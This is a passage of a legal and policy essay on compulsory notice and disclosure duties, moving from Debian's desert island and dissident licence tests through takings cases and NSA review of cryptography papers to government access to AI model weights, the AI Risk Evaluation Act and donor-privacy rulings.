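The desert island test came out of an argument in January 2002 about Vim, a text editor whose maintainer wanted people to send him their changes on request. In Thomas Bushnell's version, recorded on the Debian Wiki, a group of people cut off on an island want to share the program among themselves. The maintainer flies over and drops a message demanding their changes. They can read the message but cannot reply, so they cannot share modified copies without breaking the licence. Bushnell concluded that a licence is free only if such a group could comply with it.

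The FAQ replaces the group with a single castaway who has a solar-powered computer and must be able to modify the software and share it legally with friends on the island. The test explicitly rules out duties that arise only on request, so it is stricter than the Foundation's rule, which allows a previous developer to ask for a copy.

The dissident test came from a dispute about Mixmaster, a program for sending anonymous email. Its licence required anyone who distributed a modified version to email the source code to a company called Anonymizer and grant it a permanent right to use the code. Ristuccia (2001), in *mixmaster 2.9, 3.0 license*, objected that nobody could distribute new versions if Anonymizer went out of business or stopped accepting email. Emailing frequent or large changes could also be a heavy burden on someone with a slow or expensive connection.

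He then asked readers to imagine a political dissident who sends short anonymous reports to foreign news agencies. Each transmission could reveal the dissident's location, so he keeps it brief and leaves at once. He finds a security flaw in Mixmaster and wants to pass a corrected copy to friends by hand. The licence would require him to email a large file to Anonymizer if he did, so he must either risk being located or let his friends go on using the unsafe version.

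The FAQ made the test more general and changed the danger the dissident faces. Ristuccia's dissident was at risk only from being on the air too long, not from Anonymizer. The FAQ's dissident lives in a totalitarian state and wants to hide from its government that he has a copy of the program, who changed it, and what the changes were. The FAQ concludes that a licence may not require people to send changes to anyone except those who receive the program from them. This exception lets the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known free-software licence, pass the test. The GPL requires people to mark the files they have changed, but, as one contributor explained in 2005, they need to reveal this only to the people they give copies to.

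*How the tests link to the DFSG* (MJR, 2008), by MJ Ray, a regular on the list, connects the desert island test to guidelines 1, 2 and 3, which cover free redistribution, source code and modified versions. It bases the dissident test on guideline 1 and on guideline 5, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups. The reasoning from guideline 1 is that a licence may not restrict "any party" from giving the software away, and a duty to report changes restricts anyone who cannot safely or physically report them.

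Guideline 1 bars licences from charging a royalty or fee for selling the software as part of a larger collection. In the Vim argument, Branden Robinson wrote that Debian in practice read this as a ban on "consideration of any kind", including registration and the forced disclosure of information about users. On this reading, requiring users to give their names makes a program non-free, just as charging them ten dollars would. The guideline's text is much narrower, as Robinson's own paraphrase shows.

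### The standing of the tests

The tests have no official force. Debian's *License information* describes the debian-legal mailing list as advisory and leaves decisions to package maintainers and the archive's administrators. Moen (2007), in *Question on OSD #5*, wrote that the tests and the FAQ had no role in governing the project and were the personal views of several people who posted to the list. According to the FAQ, a program may fail a test as worded and still be free. But a licence that most of the list's contributors reject is unlikely to win easy approval from the maintainers and administrators.

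Some contributors thought the dissident test had no basis in the guidelines, and one complained in 2005 that it stretched the text in ways its drafters never intended. Anthony Towns argued in 2008 that failing the test matters only to people who mean to break their own country's law but still want to respect copyright. In 2012 Osamu Aoki asked why anyone who defies a regime under threat of death would hesitate to break a minor licence term. Ray replied that a dissident may fight an oppressive state and still want to respect the wishes of fellow programmers.

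Aoki is probably right that most dissidents would ignore a condition that endangered them. But that is a poor defence of the condition, because the purpose of a licence is to set out what people may do with the author's consent.

A contributor raised a more difficult objection through a parody, imagining a lunatic who threatens to kill anyone who distributes GPL software with its source code. Complying with the GPL would then be deadly, so the tests would make the GPL non-free, which nobody in the discussion believed. The parody shows that danger alone cannot make a licence unacceptable, since a third party can make any act dangerous. The tests also need a principle about who receives the information. Under the GPL, people give source code to recipients they have chosen. A notice clause makes them contact somebody they might otherwise have avoided, and the parody does not address that difference.

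### Licences that the Open Source Initiative approved

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) keeps a list of licences that meet its Open Source Definition. Perens adapted the definition from Debian's guidelines, and the two texts are still very similar, but OSI reached a different conclusion about notice requirements. It approved Apple's first licence, which included the web form and the compulsory publication that the Foundation called fatal.

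It also approved the Reciprocal Public License, written by the software company Technical Pursuit. The Foundation classes that licence as non-free, partly because it requires people who publish a modified version to notify the original developer and requires organisations to publish versions they use only internally. The Foundation had found the same two faults in Apple's licence.

The NASA Open Source Agreement, another licence on OSI's list, is a weaker example because recipients can ignore its requests for notice without breaching it. In version 1.3, NASA asks each recipient to register on its website so that it can track usage, and asks anyone who releases a modified version to tell it where to find that version. In its FAQ, Debian likewise recommends that authors who would like a postcard from every user request one rather than require it. The Foundation rejects the NASA agreement because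 of an unrelated clause, which requires changes to be the contributor's original creation.

People working from almost identical texts therefore disagreed about whether a compulsory notice was acceptable. The guidelines do not explicitly forbid one, so a literal reading, which OSI seems to have used, can allow it. The Foundation and the debian-legal contributors reached the opposite conclusion by considering what the freedoms were for.

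### Danger, inability and central control

Ristuccia's three complaints about Mixmaster (the danger to the dissident, the difficulty of sending, and the dependence on one company) recur in nearly every later argument about notices. They apply differently to a public law, especially one that exempts small developers and keeps filings confidential.

A duty to send notice can endanger the sender whether it comes from a licence or a statute. A statute can make the danger worse, because the notice goes straight to the government, whereas Ristuccia's dissident only risked exposure while sending it to a private company. Confidentiality does little for someone who fears the officials who read the filing. It helps more against competitors, criminals and foreign governments, provided that the agency keeps the filing to itself. A size threshold protects the lone dissident much better by exempting him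 altogether, but a large organisation with reason to fear the state would still have to file.

A licence condition binds the dissident wherever he lives, whereas a law passed by a democratic government abroad normally binds him only if he does business there. The worst case in the FAQ therefore arises mainly when his own government imposes the duty. He would already face more serious problems in that situation, and having to register would add to them.

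What happens to someone who cannot comply depends more on how the duty works than on whether a law or a licence imposes it. The castaway may not share the program because permission depends on a notice he cannot send. Apple's licence went further and ended immediately if local law prevented someone from fully meeting its main conditions, a clause that remains in version 2.0. A legislature can write a law with the same defect, and the US encryption rule came close, since code stayed under export control until its author had sent the email. But a legislature can also excuse people who could not have complied, allow late filings, or impose a modest fine without making the release itself unlawful.

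A revenue threshold mostly solves the problem of the castaway who cannot send notice, because a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can. It does not help if companies must report information that nobody has, such as the names of everyone with a copy of a freely downloadable program.

Licences and statutes differ most in who exercises central control. Part of the objection to Apple was that a private company would collect the notices, receive special rights over other people's work, and might one day disappear or turn hostile. A public agency normally has a successor if the government abolishes it, and courts and legislators can restrain it. A law that requires one form at one office is also far easier to comply with than the many separate duties that worry Debian. Debian had more than 10,000 packages when contributors drafted the FAQ, and if each author could impose even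 a small duty, the total would be unmanageable. The FAQ gives the example of someone who must monitor 400 websites to use a computer legally.

However, a public register is meant to give a single body knowledge of every release, which Apple's licence did only incidentally. Anyone who dislikes central knowledge itself, as Stallman's "bad feeling" suggests he may have, has more reason to object to the register. A register is also harder to refuse. Programmers who disliked Apple's terms could use other software, and Apple rewrote the terms three times in just over four years, but a developer who dislikes a statute has to persuade a legislature or a court.

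The Foundation's defence of private use also applies to some laws. A duty that begins when a developer releases software does not affect private changes. But a duty that covers software a company only develops or uses internally intrudes on the same privacy that Apple's licence did, though a confidential filing to an agency is much less intrusive than publishing the source code.

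## Duties to give the government a copy

An American who published encryption code under the 2000 rule could send the government a copy of the code instead of its web address. The author lost nothing by doing so, because anyone could download the same code. A duty to hand over a copy is a heavier burden when copies are expensive to make, or when their contents are valuable because they are secret. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the US government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Two decisions under that clause, one about books and one about pesticides, are the best guide to how courts would treat a demand for a copy of an AI model.

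### A small publisher and the Library of Congress

Valancourt Books reprints rare and out-of-print fiction. It operates from the home that its founder, James Jenkins, shares with his husband in Richmond, Virginia, and prints a book only when somebody orders one. In June 2018 the Copyright Office wrote to demand a copy of each of 341 of its books for the Library of Congress.

The Copyright Office relied on section 407 of the Copyright Act, which requires the copyright owner of a work published in the United States to deposit two copies within three months. For most books, the Office's regulations require only one. An owner who does not comply with a written demand owes up to $250 for each work plus the retail price of the copies, and another $2,500 for wilful or repeated refusal. The Office made such demands for 27,847 titles in a little over six years.

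Valancourt replied the next day that compliance would cost more than $2,500, which it could not afford, and offered to sell the government the books at cost. The Office found that some of the books were entirely in the public domain, cut the list to 240 and repeated its threat. At $250 a book, the fines could have reached $60,000 before the other charges. Valancourt sued in August 2018, claiming that the demand took its property without payment and burdened its freedom of speech. A district court rejected both claims in 2021 because it regarded deposit as a condition that publishers accept in exchange for copyright.

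The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick Garland* (2023). If the government physically takes someone's property, it must pay, and this applies to books as much as to land. It doesn't have to pay if the owner voluntarily gives up the property in exchange for a government benefit. The case therefore depended on whether Valancourt would receive any such benefit for its books.

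Authors once got copyright protection in return for their copies. The first copyright law, of 1790, required a deposit to obtain copyright, and under the 1909 law authors lost their copyright if they ignored a demand for a copy. In 1976 Congress made copyright automatic from the moment an author writes a work down, and removed loss of copyright as a penalty for failing to deposit. In 1988 it stopped requiring a copyright notice, because an international treaty, the Berne Convention, does not let its members make copyright depend on formalities. Section 407 now states that deposit is not a condition of copyright. A publisher who sent the books in 2018 had the same rights as one who refused, and government lawyers could not name any extra benefit.

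Section 408 of the same Act creates a second kind of deposit, which the Congressional Research Service calls "permissive" in *D.C. Circuit Finds Mandatory Copyright Deposit Requirement an Unconstitutional Taking*. An owner who chooses to register a copyright sends a copy with the application, and in return can sue infringers. The D.C. Circuit used this as an example of a deposit that does give the owner a benefit.

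The government also argued that Valancourt could keep its books and pay the fine, or give up its copyrights. The court held that a fine for refusing to surrender property is itself a burden on that property. As for giving up copyright, the government did not mention this option until the lawsuit, and the Office's manual described only a procedure with a $125 fee. The court left open whether the demand would be lawful if owners had a free and well-publicised way to give up copyright.

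The appeals court also left open whether the Office may demand electronic copies, which neither side had asked it to decide. During the lawsuit, the Office had offered to accept files instead of printed books. Valancourt refused because other small publishers would still face the original demand and because it had probably lost some of the files, in part through a burglary. The court did not rule on the free-speech claim either.

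The reasoning about books does not transfer easily to AI, because a developer who sends the government a file still has the file, while a publisher who surrenders a printed book can no longer use or sell that copy. The district court had said it was "not at all clear" how takings law would apply to digital copies.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

A developer that gives the government a secret file may lose the secrecy, and the Supreme Court has ruled on when that loss counts as a taking. A company must register a pesticide before selling it in the United States and supply research on its safety. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has handled registration since 1970. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on such research. Amendments to the law in 1978 allowed the EPA to disclose much of this research to the public and, after a period of exclusive use, to rely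 on it when judging a competitor's product. Monsanto objected to these uses of its data, though it did not dispute that the government could regulate pesticides.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property. A trade secret owner's most important right is to keep others from using the secret. Disclosure ends that right, so the Court thought it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its own data.

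Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and the law had changed twice. From October 1978, the statute set out how the EPA could use and disclose data, so there was no taking if a company submitted data on those terms in return for permission to sell its product. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute had guaranteed protection for data that a company marked as trade secrets. If the EPA broke that guarantee, it would be taking property unless the statute's compensation scheme covered the company's loss.

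Before October 1972 the statute did not address the disclosure of safety data. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, already punished officials who disclosed secrets without legal authority, but the Court rejected Monsanto's argument that this was enough protection. It reasoned that without an express promise, a company in an industry that had long worried the public had to expect that the government might one day decide to publish the data. Justice O'Connor did not join this part of the opinion.

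The U.S. Supreme Court held that even where there was a taking, Monsanto could only seek compensation afterward, and that the lower court had been wrong to block the EPA with an injunction. Compensation is an awkward remedy for an AI developer because a court would have to price a model whose value can depend on how far ahead of its competitors it is that month.

### What counts as a benefit

Together, the two decisions allow a government to demand property without paying if the owner knows the terms in advance, the terms serve a legitimate purpose, and the owner gets a real benefit in return. Monsanto got such a benefit, permission to sell pesticides, but Valancourt did not. The same duty can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on what the statute gives the owner in return. Congress made the book deposit requirement unconstitutional, at least as the Office enforced it against Valancourt,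 by making copyright easier to obtain.

Almost any demand could pass this test if a legislature could forbid an ordinary activity and then offer permission as the benefit. The Supreme Court limited this tactic in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), on which the D.C. Circuit relied. The government had required raisin growers to surrender part of their crop and argued that in exchange they could sell the rest. The Court replied that growers were already entitled to sell their produce, as a basic use of their own property, and distinguished this from a licence to sell dangerous chemicals.

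A court would have to decide whether releasing a frontier model is more like selling raisins or selling pesticides. The government could point to the damage a capable model might do. A developer could reply that people have always released software without permission, and that the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger* that publishing source code is speech. The government's case seems stronger for paid access to a hosted model than for publication of the weights, because the freedom to publish is not something the state grants. *Monsanto* also depended partly on the long history of pesticide regulation. AI has caused much public concern but has no comparable history of regulation.

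### Cryptography papers sent to the NSA

In the early 1980s cryptography researchers agreed to a milder arrangement, under which the NSA asked for copies of papers and authors could refuse. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces it to a dispute that began in 1977. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, had scheduled a symposium with several papers on new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, warned in a letter that the authors and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer, who gave only his home address, turned out to work for the NSA. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. The NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress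 the work, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer wrote on his own initiative.

The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described it to anyone but federal agents. The Patent Office gave no reason or end date for the order, and rescinded it after protests.

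Research grants were a third source of friction. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that publishing the likely results of proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both anyway. Adleman's grant required him to submit any results that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected that this clause was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography research to the NSA when seeking comments from other specialists. MIT negotiated different terms.

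That same year, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a nine-member study group that included the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

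Under the group's plan, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly, with reasons "to the extent feasible" for any change, deletion or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the result.

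Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems, and that a voluntary system might be a first step toward a compulsory one. The NSA, by contrast, feared that a paper with a radical breakthrough might get through, and it disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did.

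By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It found security problems in two, and the authors and the agency resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. The record is good but covers a short trial, and the wider dispute continued. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) still listed the NSA's review of papers among the causes of conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

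Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the plan for NSA review of cryptography papers. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, few of their papers caused problems, and the NSA used cryptography itself. The closest present-day counterpart is federal access to unreleased AI models, and frontier AI has a similarly small number of developers. But reviewing a model takes far more time and equipment than reviewing a paper, which an NSA mathematician could judge by reading it. Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its weights, so officials have to run and test it.

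The authors were also about to publish, so sending the NSA a manuscript caused some delay and perhaps an argument but did not reveal anything they meant to keep secret. A developer preparing an open-weight release is in much the same position. A company that sells hosted access, by contrast, does not plan to give outsiders the weights.

### A copy, supervised access or a description

A government has three main ways to find out what a model can do. It can require the developer to hand over the weights, to let officials test the model on the developer's own computers, or to describe the model in writing.

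Officials who have the weights can test the model without the developer watching, which matters if the questions are classified, such as those about nuclear weapons design. They can also retrain the model to see how easily someone could strip out its safeguards, and examine their copy after an accident even if the developer has closed down or stopped cooperating. But they need enough specialised hardware to run it, and the weights alone do not reproduce the product customers use, because a hosted service adds filters, instructions and connections to other software. An agency that tests only the weights may find dangers that the filters block, or miss dangers that arise only when the model can use a web browser. The agency also needs a new copy whenever the developer retrains the model.

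Supervised access can provide most of this. Officials can ask the developer to turn off the filters, or to retrain the model for a test and report how it behaves. But they then have to trust the developer, which could show them a tamer version than the one it sells and can record the questions they ask. A hash would help with the first problem. This is a short code computed from the file of weights. It does not reveal the weights, but it almost certainly changes if even one of them does. Officials can record the hash of the weights they test and later check it against the weights the developer has put into service, though for a hosted model somebody has to go in and run the check.

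In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a proposal to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test AI companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act, a House bill, would instead have the government license independent organisations to assess the companies.

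A written description costs the least of the three and gives officials the least to check. The developer can report only what it knows, and it may not have noticed all of a model's abilities. A description still helps officials decide which models to test, and can be enough when they mainly want to know that a model exists and whom to call.

However, a developer can also lose valuable property by filing only a description. All of the property in *Monsanto* was written information. A page explaining an unusually efficient training method could be worth more to a competitor than the weights of a model that will be out of date in a year, and it is much easier to leak. A filing that gives the model's name, training compute and safety test results exposes far less than one that explains how the developer built it.

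Copies carry the greatest risk of theft, because each one gives thieves another place to try. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing a model from its developer. If an agency with equally good security holds a second copy, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 4 percent (1 − 0.98²). If the agency's own risk is only 0.5 percent, the total is still about 2.5 percent (1 − 0.98 × 0.995). These invented numbers assume that the two risks are independent, but a second copy always adds some risk. With a central store, thieves who want the models of five companies might also need only one successful break-in instead of five.

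Supervised access avoids the extra copy of the weights, although visitors and remote connections introduce some security risks. A description of the model contains no weights to steal, and some proposals for a register don't include weights in the filing.

Most of these drawbacks disappear once a developer has published the weights. The government can download them like anyone else, and they no longer contain a secret it could take. A duty to deposit an open-weight model would matter only before publication, or if it also covered training data and code that the developer had kept private.

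### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the energy secretary the "materials and information necessary" for the programme. These could include the system's code, training data, weights and interface, as well as detailed information about its training and design.

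Nobody could deploy such a system without complying. Deployment includes selling access and releasing an open-source system. Anyone who broke either rule would be fined at least $1,000,000 for each day of the violation, with no maximum.

The bill requires a developer to supply a copy only when asked, so the secretary could decide to ask for less. The word "necessary" also gives a developer room to argue that supervised access would be enough. But a developer that withheld its weights for thirty days while contesting a request would risk a fine of at least $30 million, and the bill provides no procedure for settling the dispute first.

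The bill has no revenue threshold, and it defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for use in commerce. A programmer who downloads an open-weight model of that size, substantially modifies it and publishes the result would therefore seem to be covered. The programmer would not have the original training data to hand over if the secretary asked for it, and the bill makes no explicit exception for people who cannot comply.

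Under the takings cases, the ban on deployment looks like an attempt at an exchange, in which a developer supplies the materials and may then release its system. Whether permission to release is a real benefit depends on whether AI systems are more like the raisins or the pesticides in those cases. But the duty to supply materials also applies to a company that has only taken steps to begin training, and a company that refuses the secretary's request faces a daily fine whether or not it deploys anything. A developer that decided against release could still have to hand over its weights and get nothing in return. This is close to the demand on Valancourt, except that the property is a file. Congress could reduce the problem by limiting the duty to systems that a developer intends to deploy.

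The bill contains no promise of confidentiality, no security standard for the materials and no provision for compensation. Under *Monsanto*, the lack of a promise would leave a developer that supplied its weights in much the same position as a pesticide maker before 1972. The Trade Secrets Act would deter officials from leaking the weights, but the developer would have no assurance that Congress would not authorise disclosure later. If hackers stole the weights from the department, the developer would probably have no takings claim, since the government would not have chosen to disclose them. The department has long experience of guarding nuclear weapons secrets, but the bill also calls for independent third-party assessments where feasible, which could give outside contractors access to the weights.

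The bill would not give the secretary an explicit power to refuse a release, and poor test results would not break any rule. But the bill does not define what it means to "participate" in the programme and sets no deadline for finishing a test, so officials might still hold up a release by saying that testing was incomplete. The *Bernstein* panel objected to this kind of open-ended delay.

Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025), called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" certain to grow into active regulation, because it combines a duty to supply information with a penalty. Davida had made much the same prediction about voluntary review. The bill's text supports the prediction unusually well, since it requires the secretary to recommend to Congress, within 360 days, a permanent oversight system that includes licensing requirements, and to develop options that may include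 nationalisation. However, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and any change to the 10^26 threshold would need a joint resolution.

The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and a year later its sponsors were still asking for a vote. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported on 15 September that the sponsors had written to congressional leaders, arguing that recent break-ins by AI agents had shown the danger and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned against stifling innovation, and President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation.

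Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote on 1 December that the form of Congress's work on AI was still unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the Hawley and Blumenthal bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

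## Reports that name recipients, members or customers

A developer that gives the government its model weights gives up something of its own, but one that files a customer list mostly exposes its customers, who did not choose to file anything and may never learn of the filing.

Two parts of the US Constitution limit the government's power to demand such lists. The First Amendment protects the freedom to join with others to promote a cause, and the Supreme Court has held that this includes some freedom to do so without telling the state. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but when a business holds the records, it mostly protects the business and does little for the people named in them. Political groups have had much more success than bank customers in challenging these demands in court.

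### Members, teachers and readers

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) for operating in the state without registering as an out-of-state corporation. He demanded its records, including the name and address of every member in Alabama. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021), the NAACP acknowledged that it operated in Alabama and supplied the names of its directors and officers, the number of its members and their dues. It refused to name ordinary members, so a state court held it in contempt and fined it $100,000.

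The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. The Court reasoned that fear of the same treatment would drive members out and keep others from joining. Alabama wanted the list only to check whether the NAACP had complied with the registration law, and it could do that without the members' names.

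*NAACP v. Alabama* began as a dispute about registration, and the NAACP never objected to naming the people who ran it. The ruling is therefore little help to a developer that does not want to name a responsible executive. It is much more relevant if the registration office also asks for the names of recipients, members or customers.

Two years later, in *Shelton v. Tucker*, the Court struck down an Arkansas statute that required teachers in state schools to list every organisation they belonged to or regularly supported. The state could ask about teachers' fitness to teach, but it had no need to know about every church, party and club. The Court thought teachers would avoid groups that might displease the officials who controlled their careers, even if they never published the lists.

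*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a 1962 statute under which the Post Office held back unsealed mail from abroad that the Treasury considered communist political propaganda. The Post Office sent the addressee a card and delivered the mail only if the addressee returned the card to request it. Corliss Lamont, who published political pamphlets, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him.

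The Court ruled for Lamont without dissent. Justice Douglas wrote that the government could not make people perform an official act before they received their mail. He thought anyone in a sensitive job, such as a teacher, would hesitate to ask the government for something it had labelled propaganda. The Post Office had kept lists of the people who asked. It stopped shortly before the ruling, but the Court still struck down the statute.

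If a model counts as expression, a rule requiring people to identify themselves to an agency before downloading it would closely resemble the Post Office's card requirement. A report the developer files afterwards is milder, because nobody has to wait for the model or ask an official for it.

### Donor lists and exacting scrutiny

The Supreme Court allows some lists of political supporters, even public ones. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) upheld a federal law that required candidates and political committees to report the name, address and contributions of anyone who gave more than $100 in a year, and the Federal Election Commission to publish the reports. The Court accepted that donors have much the same interest in privacy as members, but it upheld the law because the reports informed voters, deterred corruption and helped officials detect illegally large gifts. The plaintiffs also had no evidence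 of reprisals like those in Alabama. The Court suggested that a minor party with such evidence could win an exemption.

In *Buckley*, the Court applied exacting scrutiny, which requires the government to show a substantial relation between the information it demands and a sufficiently important interest. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a case about charities in California, the Court made clear that the demand must also be narrowly tailored to that interest. The government does not have to use the least intrusive method, but it has to keep the demand in proportion to the need.

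Charities that raise money in California have to register with the state's attorney general and generally renew every year. More than 100,000 were registered in 2021, and about 60,000 renewed each year, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Charities had to file a copy of Schedule B with each renewal. This federal tax form lists the names and addresses of donors who gave more than $5,000 in a year or, for some charities, more than 2 percent of all contributions.

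Two charities had left their donors' names out since 2001. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation promotes free markets and limited government, and the Thomas More Law Center litigates over religious freedom and what it calls family values. The state did little about missing forms until 2010, when it began sending thousands of warning letters. It eventually threatened to suspend the two charities' registrations and fine their directors and officers, and both charities sued.

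California treated the forms as confidential but failed to keep many of them private. During the lawsuit, the Foundation found nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on the attorney general's public website, including dozens the day before the trial. One of the Foundation's expert witnesses found that he could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address. The state later began to scan its websites for forms posted by mistake. An appeals court thought this made another leak unlikely, but the trial judge thought donors still had good reason to worry. Both charities had evidence of past threats against their staff or supporters.

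The state also made little use of the forms. A supervising auditor testified that his section had carried out about 540 investigations in ten years and had used a Schedule B in five of them. The U.S. District Court relied on this testimony in *Thomas More Law Center v. Kamala Harris* (2016). The parallel ruling in the Foundation's case, reprinted in Tax Notes' *Collection of Nonprofit's Donor Information Is Unconstitutional*, similarly concluded that the office did not need the form in its daily work, since nobody had noticed for years that names were missing.

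The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the charities. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that preventing charity fraud is an important interest, but he found a "dramatic mismatch" between that interest and a demand for donors' names from tens of thousands of charities. The trial court had not found one case in which collecting the form before an investigation had helped the state. The state could send a subpoena or an audit letter once it had a reason to investigate, and it had never considered relying on these instead. It argued that a letter might prompt a dishonest charity to destroy evidence, but the majority thought its witnesses had failed to support this claim. Roberts considered the remaining reason, administrative convenience, too weak.

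He gave little weight to the state's promise of confidentiality, because people may be reluctant to associate with a group even if only officials will know. He also gave little weight to the fact that the federal tax authorities already had the same forms. He wrote that each new demand adds to the deterrent, and that a charity that refused California's demand could lose the right to operate there, whereas the federal government asks for the names in connection with a tax exemption. The Court struck down the requirement for every charity, including those whose donors would not have minded disclosure.

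The six justices in the majority disagreed on how strict the test should be. Roberts and two others would apply exacting scrutiny to all compelled disclosure of associations. Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means, and Justices Alito and Gorsuch left the choice open because California failed both tests. But all six required narrow tailoring, so a state that demands a list of supporters will probably have to show at least that its demand is narrowly tailored.

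Justice Sotomayor's dissent is strongest when it objects that the ruling protects donors who face no danger. The Court had previously asked plaintiffs to show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals, and she objected that it now presumed a burden on the donors of every orchestra and Little League team in California. She argued that most donors like publicity, citing a study in which anonymous gifts made up less than 1 percent of donations to two law schools and a university. She also disputed the finding that officials hardly used the forms. One of the section's leaders had testified that she consulted them "all the time" when deciding whether to pursue a complaint, and the section received as many as 100 complaints a month.

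Both accounts of how officials used the forms could be true, since a lawyer may check the form for every complaint and seldom learn anything from it. But the state had to show that it needed the names before a complaint arrived, and checking the forms afterward does not show that.

Other states had similar rules, including New York, whose requirement a federal appeals court upheld in 2018. That court relied heavily on the state's policy of keeping the forms confidential. The Congressional Research Service thought this would be a weaker defence after the California ruling. The Service also noted that courts may be more lenient when a business must disclose plain facts about its own products. A developer's report of how much compute it used to train a model could qualify, but a list of the model's users fits less easily because it also describes the users.

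### The New Jersey subpoena

The Court returned to donor lists in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided on 29 April 2026. First Choice is a religious charity that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general sent it a subpoena for 28 categories of documents, including the name, address, phone number and employer of everyone who had donated by any means other than one webpage. Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026) explains that the state meant to contact a sample of donors to find out whether they had believed the centre provided abortions. Nobody had complained to the state about First Choice, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026).

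First Choice sued in federal court. The subpoena had no force until a state court ordered First Choice to obey it, so two lower courts decided that it had not yet caused any harm and refused to consider the claim. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donors' names burdens their freedom of association as soon as an official makes it, since donors may stop giving and the group may soften its message while the demand is outstanding.

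New Jersey pointed out that donors could still give anonymously through the exempt webpage. The Court replied that the state could not make a group use a channel of the state's choosing for its private dealings with supporters. The Court was also not swayed by the possibility that a state court would order officials to keep the names secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) that the Court was concerned that hackers or careless officials could expose even a confidential file.

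The ruling settled only that First Choice could bring its claim in federal court, which is less than some of the celebrations suggested. The justices sent the case back to the Third Circuit without deciding whether the subpoena was lawful. New Jersey has a better argument on tailoring than California had, since it was investigating one organisation and had a plan for using the names, but the lack of any complaint weakens that argument. A group that receives such a demand mainly gains time, because it can go to federal court before it hands anything over.

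### Bank records and hotel registers

Banks have reported on their customers for more than fifty years. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were using cash and foreign accounts to hide money. Under the Treasury's regulations, banks had to record who their customers were, keep copies of most cheques over $100, and report cash transactions over $10,000 with the customer's name. A bankers' association, a bank, several customers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged these requirements.

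The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Court did not regard requiring banks to keep records of their customers' transactions as a search, because a bank is a party to those transactions. Officials still needed a subpoena or other legal process to see the records. The Court considered the required reports of large cash transactions a reasonable way to enforce the law. It did not consider the customers' own objections to those reports, because the customers who sued had not shown that they had ever made a cash transaction large enough to report.

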